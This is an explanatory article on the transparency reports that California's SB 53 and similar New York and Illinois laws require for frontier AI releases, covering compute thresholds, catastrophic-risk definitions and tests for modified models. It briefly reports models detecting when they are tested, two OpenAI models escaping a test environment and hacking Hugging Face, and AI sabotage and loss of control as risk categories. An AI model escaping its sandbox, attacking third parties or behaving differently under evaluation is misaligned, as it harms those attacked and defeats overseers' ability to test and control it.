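# Transparency reports required by law when a frontier AI model is released

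## Background: the laws and the problem they address

The developer of a very large AI model must publish a transparency report on its website when it releases the model. The report contains basic facts about the model, and a developer with high revenue must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. California has required the report since 1 January 2026 under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York and Illinois have enacted similar requirements, which take effect on 1 January 2027.

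The AI company Anthropic released its language model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the second month SB 53 was in effect. The accompanying *System Card* (2026) covers the model's abilities in software engineering and office work, tests of its safeguards, and assessments of its honesty and of its safety when it acts as an agent. SB 53 lets a developer include the required information in a larger document, so a system card can serve as the transparency report. The law required a report for this release if the model's training had passed the statute's computing threshold. Anthropic's description of Claude Opus 4.6 as "a frontier model" does not show whether it had, because the industry uses the phrase more loosely than the law does.

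### Models, tests and safeguards

The three state laws concern foundation models. California's statute, which the AI-law archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. This definition covers the model behind a general-purpose chatbot but not a program that only recommends films. Companies often build many products on a single foundation model, and users may not know which model those products depend on.

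A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. SB 53 treats a foundation model as a frontier model when its training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A processor performing a quadrillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, so developers run many thousands of processors at once.

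A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm in the wrong hands or without human control. Testers might ask it to plan the production of a pathogen or to break into a practice computer network. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) collected several results that companies had published by mid-2025. OpenAI reported that some of its biology tests indicated its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks, meaning that a revision within months might reach the level Google considered critical.

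A safeguard is a measure that makes such harm less likely. A developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run a filter that blocks them, or guard the weights so that nobody can steal the model and remove its restrictions. Developers often use test results to choose a model's safeguards. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The tests are weak, however. Bommasani and colleagues described evaluation methods as nascent and ad hoc, and noted evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, in which case a test may understate the danger.

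Companies write down their rules for testing and safeguards in a frontier AI framework. SB 53 defines the term as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large frontier developer, meaning one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to describe, among other things:

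- the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies in response;
- how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- its use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- its security for unreleased weights, its response to safety incidents and its internal governance;
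- how it decides that a changed model needs a new transparency report.

The developer chooses the thresholds itself. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

### Catastrophic risk

The risk summaries in a transparency report concern catastrophic risk only, and the statutory definition is narrow. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. The first is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the second is property damage or loss above $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

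- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision;
- evades the control of its developer or its user.

There are four exclusions. A risk does not count if it comes from information that people can find in substantially similar form outside a foundation model. Lawful activity of the federal government does not count either, nor does harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so a loss of billions in a company's market value would not by itself meet the $1 billion test.

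The exclusion for public information reflects the California Report's advice that policymakers consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what older tools such as search engines already allow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill for legislators, explains that a search engine might point a person to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could combine that information and guide the person through making a pathogen.

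SB 53's definition excludes many harms. Thousands of separate frauds that together cost more than $1 billion do not qualify, because they are not a single incident. On a plain reading, a cyberattack in which human criminals direct the model at each step is not the second kind of incident either, because humans are supervising it. Bommasani and colleagues sorted AI risks by strength of evidence. They classed the evidence of harm as established for scams, sexual abuse imagery, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations, and as unclear but growing for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. SB 53's definition draws almost entirely on the latter group. A transparency report can therefore fully comply with the law without mentioning the harms that people most often suffer from AI today.

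An earlier version of California's bill set the threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a previous analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York and Illinois adopted California's final definition, with the same figures and exclusions.

### Other duties in the same laws

SB 53 contains several other duties that readers can mistake for the transparency report:

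- The frontier AI framework is a standing rulebook for all of a large developer's frontier models, while a transparency report concerns the release of one model.
- Incident reports go to the state after something has gone wrong, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and a developer has 15 days from discovery to file one with California's Office of Emergency Services.
- Whistleblower protection bars a developer from silencing or punishing employees responsible for managing safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities or to certain colleagues.

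Large developers also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

### The SB 1047 veto and the California Report

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law would have required much more than disclosure. SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have needed safety protocols before training began, including the ability to shut down the whole system. The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required outside audits, created a state Board of Frontier Models, and set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, rising to 30% for repeat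 offences.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also criticised the bill for not taking into account whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, and asked for rules based on evidence.

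Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a working group, which published the California Report on 17 June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which policymakers draw on what developers know about their own technology and also make sure that outsiders can check developers' claims. Ways to check them include independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting harm after release. The report said that publication alone would often not be enough to hold a company accountable.

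The working group supported its argument with two historical cases in which the companies that knew most had reasons to keep quiet. Tobacco companies suppressed research on the harm their products did, and oil companies had internal warnings about climate change that contradicted what the industry told the public. The working group added that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies, many of which had called for transparency.

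Some critics thought disclosure mandates would do damage by exposing trade secrets and security weaknesses, slowing companies down, or compelling speech in a way the First Amendment restricts. Bommasani and colleagues replied that companies already produce much of the information for their own use, and that publishing what competitors already know does little harm. On compelled speech, they pointed to precedent that favours mandates for "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. That argument is stronger for some parts of a transparency report than for others. The languages a model supports are plainly factual, but a developer's conclusion about catastrophic risk involves judgement.

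Other critics thought disclosure would achieve too little, and warned of "transparency washing", in which companies publish more without changing what they do. The working group answered that journalists, researchers and civil society groups can act on public information. They can do so only if the information is specific enough.

### Why California made reporting compulsory

Leading developers were already publishing frameworks and documents about their models before SB 53. California's legislature acknowledged this in its findings but concluded that not all of them provided reporting that was "consistent and sufficient" to ensure transparency and protect the public. New York's legislature adopted this finding in nearly the same words.

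The California Report cited evidence for the complaint from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures against those risks, and 15% for a model's effects after release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that voluntary model cards varied so widely in detail that some models could appear inherently safer than others because of differences in their documentation.

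The legislature's findings called for reporting that was "mandatory, standardized, and objective". SB 53 makes reporting mandatory, but it is doubtful that it makes reporting standardized, because the act lists the topics a report must cover without setting a standard for how a developer should test for a risk or how much detail a summary needs. The committee's analysis described this as a "very light-touch approach". As a result, two developers can both comply and still publish reports that can't be usefully compared.

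### SB 53 and the laws that followed

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. On 9 July, three weeks after the California Report appeared, his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that would make it a disclosure law for the largest AI companies. Legislators then narrowed the bill to meet opposition. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also exempted assessments of internally used models from public disclosure. Anthropic and a coalition of labour, civil society and AI safety groups supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the trade group Chamber of Progress opposed it. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, as the law firm Goodwin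 records in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

Like SB 1047, SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it did not resolve the governor's objection to the earlier bill about size. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may call for more legislation, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. The biggest change from SB 1047 was the burden on developers, who now have to explain how they manage catastrophic risk and follow their own published rules.

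The loss of the audit requirement weakened the "verify" half of the approach. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Ziosi, Scott Singer and other colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. That description is generous for transparency reports, because no official has to check them before or after they appear. The act does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, and the Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation.

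New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Hochul had concerns about the original and signed it only after lawmakers agreed to change it. The amendment, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the original article with a text close to California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The act takes effect on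 1 January 2027.

Illinois enacted the third law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first of the three laws to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, a requirement that California had removed. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, however, the audits and the duty to have a framework begin only on 1 January 2028. Throughout 2027, therefore, Illinois will require large developers to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that it does not yet require. This gap should matter little, because the same companies will generally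 need a framework under California law.

Supporters of these laws tend to see them as a beginning. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that California had unveiled proposals for two stronger measures, emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories.

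## Which developers and models must report

SB 53 requires a developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations to publish the basic report. If its corporate group also has revenue above $500 million, the report must include summaries of catastrophic risk.

### The compute and revenue thresholds

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, based on the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it plans to take past 10^26 operations, but it owes no transparency report until it deploys the model.

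The revenue test counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning companies under common control. Alphabet's advertising income therefore counts towards the total for Google's AI laboratory. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sold very little is not a large frontier developer, since investment is not revenue. It would have to report only the basic facts, even if its model were as capable as any on the market. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 takes on the fuller duty on 1 January 2027.

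The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection favoured a revenue test to avoid overburdening small start-ups. Most of the act's other duties also apply only to developers that meet both tests, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

### How to count the operations

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. SB 53 counts the total computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

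Engineers estimate the compute for pretraining with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights. For each token, computing the model's output takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

Pretraining a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations. This is 4% below the threshold, so the developer could release the model without a transparency report. If the developer then uses another 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model. Generating an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token and training on it takes six, so 10^25 operations would be enough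 for about three trillion tokens of attempts.

The counting rule matters more now than it would have a few years ago, because a rule that counted only pretraining would miss a growing share of training compute. Pretraining made up 90% to 99% of that compute when European lawmakers drafted their AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, but developers now rely much more on later stages.

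The statute does not specify whether a developer must count abandoned training runs or the computing used to produce training data. It also counts all "integer or floating-point operations" equally, regardless of precision. Chips can perform calculations on 8-bit numbers at least twice as fast as on 16-bit numbers, so a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers can reach 10^26 operations in half the time on the same hardware.

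### Hard cases

Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens that its 400-billion-parameter model generated. Training the small model takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations, under 2% of the threshold. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10^24 more, and even if the law counts that, the total stays below a tenth of the threshold. The small model would exceed the threshold only if the large model's own training also counted. The statute adds earlier training when a developer modifies "a preceding foundation model", but distillation produces a new model with its own weights. The small model therefore most likely falls outside the law, although it may have much of the large model's ability. A company could keep the large model for internal use, sell only the small one, and owe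 no transparency report for either.

A firm that uses little computing power to fine-tune another company's model probably does not have to report. Suppose a firm adapts an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify. The original model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and the firm uses another 10^23 to adapt it. The adapted model is arguably a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But whether the firm is a frontier developer depends on how much computing power it has used itself, which is a thousandth of the threshold.

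Under the same reading, if one company releases the model from the worked example at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 10^25, the resulting model passes the threshold but neither company has used enough computing to be a frontier developer. The vetoed SB 1047 dealt with this kind of case more directly, through a fine-tuning rule that has no equivalent in SB 53. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the bill would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and passed a compute threshold.

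A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the formula should use the active parameters, the ones that process a given token. Training a model with 2 trillion total parameters, 200 billion of them active, on 40 trillion tokens takes 4.8 × 10^25 operations, about half the threshold. Using the total would give 4.8 × 10^26, ten times the number of operations performed. A model's advertised size is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether it needs a report.

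Finally, high revenue alone does not trigger any duties under SB 53. The act's duties for frontier developers do not apply to a company that has never trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A high-revenue company that has trained such a model needs a frontier AI framework for its frontier models, but it does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases a model below that threshold.

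### Anthropic's statement of December 2026

Anthropic appears to be in this last position. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, its chief science officer disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) led with this disclosure. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quoted a further remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and pointed to a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The figure therefore covers close to what SB 53 requires developers to count.

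Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models but does not name them. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the threshold and that Anthropic's larger Mythos and Fable models may well have exceeded it. If he is right, SB 53 did not require the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Nesov had earlier estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, which is at least three times too high if those models were below the threshold. Kaplan says public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

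A fixed threshold loses its meaning mainly because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many tests of AI models into a single scale, so that models with no tests in common could be compared, and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 6 × 10^26 operations this year will take 10^26 next year, and a developer could then reproduce it without having to file a report. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the value of SB 53 depends partly on whether California keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

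The threshold may still work for the strongest models, because developers can also use efficiency gains to make a better model with the same amount of computing, or with more. Training leading models takes roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), though Anthropic's disclosure two days later suggests caution about such outside figures. But the legislature wanted SB 53 to alert the public to risks from "the very most advanced" systems, and a test that leaves out models that advanced the frontier does not fully achieve this.

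Little has been lost in practice so far, because Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. But the law provides weaker protection when a document is voluntary. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to a developer's "frontier models", so it does not cover what a company writes about the risks of a model below the threshold. SB 53 separately bans large frontier developers from making misleading statements about compliance with their frameworks, so a company could still be penalized for falsely claiming in a voluntary system card that it had followed its framework. If the company published less, published late or published nothing, the state would have no remedy under SB 53.

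### How many companies the law covers

SB 53 creates no public register of frontier developers, so any count is an estimate. The cost of training puts a rough upper limit on the number. A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so reaching the law's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost around $140 million, before salaries, data and failed experiments, and few organisations can spend that much on one model.

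According to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts believed in October 2025 that only a few models had passed the threshold. More companies can now afford a training run that large, but better methods have made it less necessary. A reasonable guess is that five to ten companies will have passed the threshold by the end of 2026. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI are the most likely to be among them, and all five would also pass the revenue test. The basic report that SB 53 requires from smaller frontier developers may therefore apply to very few companies, or to none.

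Developers outside the United States can also fall under the act, because it defines a frontier developer as a "person" and doesn't limit where that person is located. On that wording, a Chinese or French company that trained a model past the threshold and sold access to Californians would have to publish the same report as a company in San Francisco. Releasing open weights also counts as deployment, because the term includes making a model available for copying or modification. Enforcing the act against a foreign company would be harder, because California's Attorney General would have to show that a court in the state had jurisdiction over the company and then collect the penalty. That may be impractical if the company has no office or assets in the United States. Foreign developers may also stay below the threshold. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations,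 a competitor abroad might be able to do the same.

### Compute compared with other tests

The original argument for a compute threshold was that larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that greater capability increases risk. People can misuse a more capable model for tasks such as hacking, and they also use it more widely and depend on it more, which makes its mistakes more harmful. Compute is also a practical measure because a developer can calculate it from its records after training and must plan it beforehand to reserve the chips. SB 53 relies on that planning when it covers a developer that "intends to use" enough computing.

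A capability test would fit the law's purpose better. It would cover an efficient model that could help someone build a weapon and leave out an inefficient one that could not. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, so the developer would not know in advance whether the law applied. The result would also depend on how hard the tester tried, and the tester would usually be the developer, which would have a reason to find that its model fell below the threshold. Ho and colleagues' combined scale might help, although they point out that most benchmarks stop distinguishing between models within months or years, because scores get too close to the maximum.

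Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits on their own progress. Kaplan welcomed the idea but identified three drawbacks, and noted that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. That is a serious weakness in a legal test, because much of a model's ability to write code or solve scientific problems now comes from that stage.

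Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish accounts, and it would cover rich developers with efficient models. A revenue test alone would miss well-funded start-ups and include retailers and banks that train modest models for their own use. Research spending avoids some of these problems. The Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill that uses spending instead of compute. A spending test would reflect the experiments behind an efficient model as well as its final training run, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. However, a research budget covers a whole company, so a law based on it would need another rule to decide which of the company's models required a report.

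Lowering the compute threshold would be simpler. The European Union already uses 10^25 for its own rules, and a California bill, AB 1, would also set a lower threshold. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, cutting the threshold tenfold offsets only about 15 months of progress. A lower threshold would also cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed 10^25 threshold on 30 November 2026. He argued, EconoTimes reported, that it would impose costs on developers of less capable systems, and that large laboratories could absorb those costs more easily than smaller rivals.

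That objection is weaker against the basic transparency report, which takes little work, than against audits or detailed risk assessments. SB 53 also limits the burden by requiring risk summaries only from companies above the revenue threshold. The legislature could extend the report to every major general-purpose model from a company that is already a large frontier developer. This would close the gap that Anthropic's statement revealed without adding any small companies, though lawmakers would have to define "major".

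### The annual review of the definitions

The California Department of Technology must make its first yearly recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027. The department can only advise on these definitions, so only the legislature can change the thresholds in them, by amending the act. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

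When the bill passed, one worry was that the law would grow to cover too much. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warned that cheaper computing could take more developers over the threshold, and presented the review as a remedy for "scope creep". Anthropic's disclosure shows that the law could also cover too little. It could do both at once, covering more mediocre models from new developers while missing efficient models from established ones.

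The department must consider several criteria, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page reproduces:

- thresholds in international standards and federal law, with a preference for matching a federal definition where that suits the act's purposes;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government;
- whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply;
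- how simple the test is;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Training compute is a simple criterion, and it lets developers know in advance whether a model will be covered. But it is hard for outsiders to verify, as the mistaken estimates for Claude show, because only the developer has the records of its training runs. Requiring developers to disclose a model's compute, even in broad bands, would help, but SB 53 does not list it among the required contents.

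The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's statement. It may still consider the statement, since the act requires it to assess recent evidence. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official listing of the report, showed no filing as of August.

Other proposals would change the law's scope more than a new threshold would. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that in August, after two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) includes recommendations that the state's Government Operations Agency prepared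 with four outside experts, separately from the Department of Technology's review. These go further and call for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". If the legislature adopted such standards, the 10^26 threshold would no longer decide which companies have safety duties, although it could still decide which releases need a transparency report.

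## When a changed model needs a new report

SB 53 requires a transparency report for a new frontier model and for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", but it does not define "substantially modified". Developers keep changing their models after release, and the meaning of that phrase determines which changes require a new report.

### What the act leaves open

Section 22757.12(a)(6) requires a large frontier developer to describe in its frontier AI framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer therefore both writes the test and applies it, and it can loosen the test later as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

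*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes SB 53 as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification" to an AI system. This combines two separate duties. A developer has to justify a material change to its framework. When it substantially modifies a model, it has to publish a transparency report but does not have to justify the change.

The act's rule for counting compute refers to "other material modifications", according to the text in AGORA. The legislature chose a different word for reports, so some changes probably add to a model's compute total without being substantial enough to require a new report.

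The act is less clear on whether a developer modifies a model by changing the software around it. Filters and tools such as web browsers are usually separate programs. The act's definition of "deploy" lists "combination with other software" as something a third party may do with a model, which suggests that the added software is not part of the model. On that reading, a company that gives an existing model a browser, or switches off a filter, has not produced a modified version. But the act defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system", and a court could read "system" to include the filters and tools that a developer supplies with the weights.

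The vetoed SB 1047 was clearer on this point. It defined post-training modifications to include removing a model's safeguards, giving it access to tools and fine-tuning it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 has no equivalent definition.

### The tests developers have published

Of Anthropic's two relevant documents, SB 53 makes only the Frontier Compliance Framework binding. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the framework and describes its risk categories, capability tiers, security and incident response, but does not explain how the framework deals with modified models.

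Anthropic's other document, its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), does contain a test. The company commits to publishing a new risk analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than every model it has already analysed in public. The earlier analysis must have covered chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment (an AI system sabotaging important work) or automated AI research. Anthropic also commits to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months.

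OpenAI (2026) announced its framework for SB 53, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. The framework contains no explicit test for a substantially modified model. The closest rule covers models subject to the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI will update its report on such a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, integrations with OpenAI's own systems that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. The framework treats the European Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document, so OpenAI may apply the rule to both, but it does not commit to doing so.

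*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organisation METR, found capability thresholds in the policies of the other large developers, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. These thresholds determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, but not how much it must change before it needs a new report, because a model can improve a great deal while staying below a threshold, or become more dangerous after passing one.

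Even so, such thresholds could be the basis for a test. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta assesses whether a model would substantially contribute to specific threat scenarios, and it could check whether an update changes the answer. According to METR, xAI, SpaceXAI's model developer, relies on quantitative benchmarks more heavily than most companies, so xAI could set a numerical trigger, such as a certain rise in a score. xAI (2025) stated that its December framework complied with SB 53, which can be true only if the framework describes some way of deciding when a modified model needs a report. xAI (2026) issued a new version effective 30 June.

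A test for whether a model has changed enough can also be based on computing or time. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a comprehensive assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one that had been given one. Anthropic defined "notably more capable" as a fourfold gain in effective compute (the number of operations, adjusted for improvements in training methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other enhancements. The current policy has no equivalent figures.

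The current tests depend instead on words such as "significantly" and "materially". Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised leading companies' frameworks more generally because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and didn't make clear who had the authority to decide. Vague wording also makes a test hard to enforce. SB 53 allows penalties when a large developer breaks its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation.

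### Smaller developers

Smaller frontier developers must also report on a substantially modified model, but the law does not require them to have a framework, so they do not have to publish how they decide whether a change is substantial. *California SB 53 — Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*, on the legal website JD Supra, advises developers to define "substantially modified" in an internal policy, which outsiders would not see, and gives fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural changes as examples.

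A developer could reasonably publish a new report whenever the basic facts in the old one change, for instance when a model begins to produce images or the developer lifts a restriction on its use. That would keep the report accurate, but a large gain in capability would not by itself prompt a new one. The gap matters little for now because there are few, if any, smaller frontier developers. The act's civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers, so a court is unlikely to settle the question in a case against a smaller one.

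### How the tests handle six kinds of change

The table applies the three published tests to the same set of changes. None of them is a declared test for SB 53. Two come from Anthropic's voluntary policy, and the 2025 version triggered an assessment rather than a publication. The third is OpenAI's rule for models under European law.

| Change | Capability gain (Anthropic, 2026) | Changed risk (OpenAI, 2026) | Compute or time (Anthropic, 2025) |
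|---|---|---|---|
| Point release, such as version 5 to 5.1 | Caught if significantly more capable than every model already analysed | Caught if capabilities or risk change materially | Caught after a fourfold gain or six months of enhancements |
| Specialised coding version | Unclear whether a gain in one field is enough | Caught if it materially increases the risk of cyberattacks | Caught if the gain appears in tests of risky abilities |
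| Faster or compressed version | Usually missed | Caught only if risk rises materially | Usually missed |
| New tools or longer autonomous running | Caught if the developer counts the added ability | Caught if the integration materially increases risk | Caught once six months of enhancements accumulate |
| Weakened safeguards | Missed until a later Risk Report | Probably caught | Missed |
| Many small updates | Caught if the baseline stays fixed | Caught if the total change is material | Caught after six months at the latest |

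OpenAI's test covers the most kinds of change because it concerns risk directly. It also requires the most judgement, since the company has to decide whether the risk has risen and whether the rise is material.

Anthropic's current test misses a different group of changes because it compares a new release with every model the company has analysed. If a developer updated a cheaper, much weaker model until it was almost as capable as its flagship, the test would not require a new analysis, on the reasoning that the public already has one for a model at least as capable. But the cheaper model may have weaker safeguards and many more users than the flagship, and the update is certainly a substantial modification in the ordinary sense of the term.

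It is hard to judge whether a specialised version needs a new report because skill in one field can carry over to another. A model that gets better at finding and fixing software bugs will probably also get better at finding bugs to exploit, even if its general knowledge stays the same. In February 2026, OpenAI's release of its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first public dispute over SB 53, when a watchdog group alleged that the release broke the law. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied.

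A faster or cheaper version can increase risk even if it is no more capable on any single attempt. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a particular network on each independent try, and an attacker can afford 50 tries. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. If a new version halves the cost per try, the attacker can afford 100 tries and the chance rises to about 63%. Savings this large are realistic. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Fable 5.1 matched or exceeded its predecessor on agentic coding benchmarks at about half the cost per task.

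New tools and longer running times can also make a model more capable without any change to its weights. A model with a code interpreter can test its own programs, and one that runs for a day instead of an hour can try more approaches. In its framework, OpenAI treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound because people may later find better ways to use the model. The law could easily fail to cover such a change, since the narrower reading of "modified" covers only the model itself.

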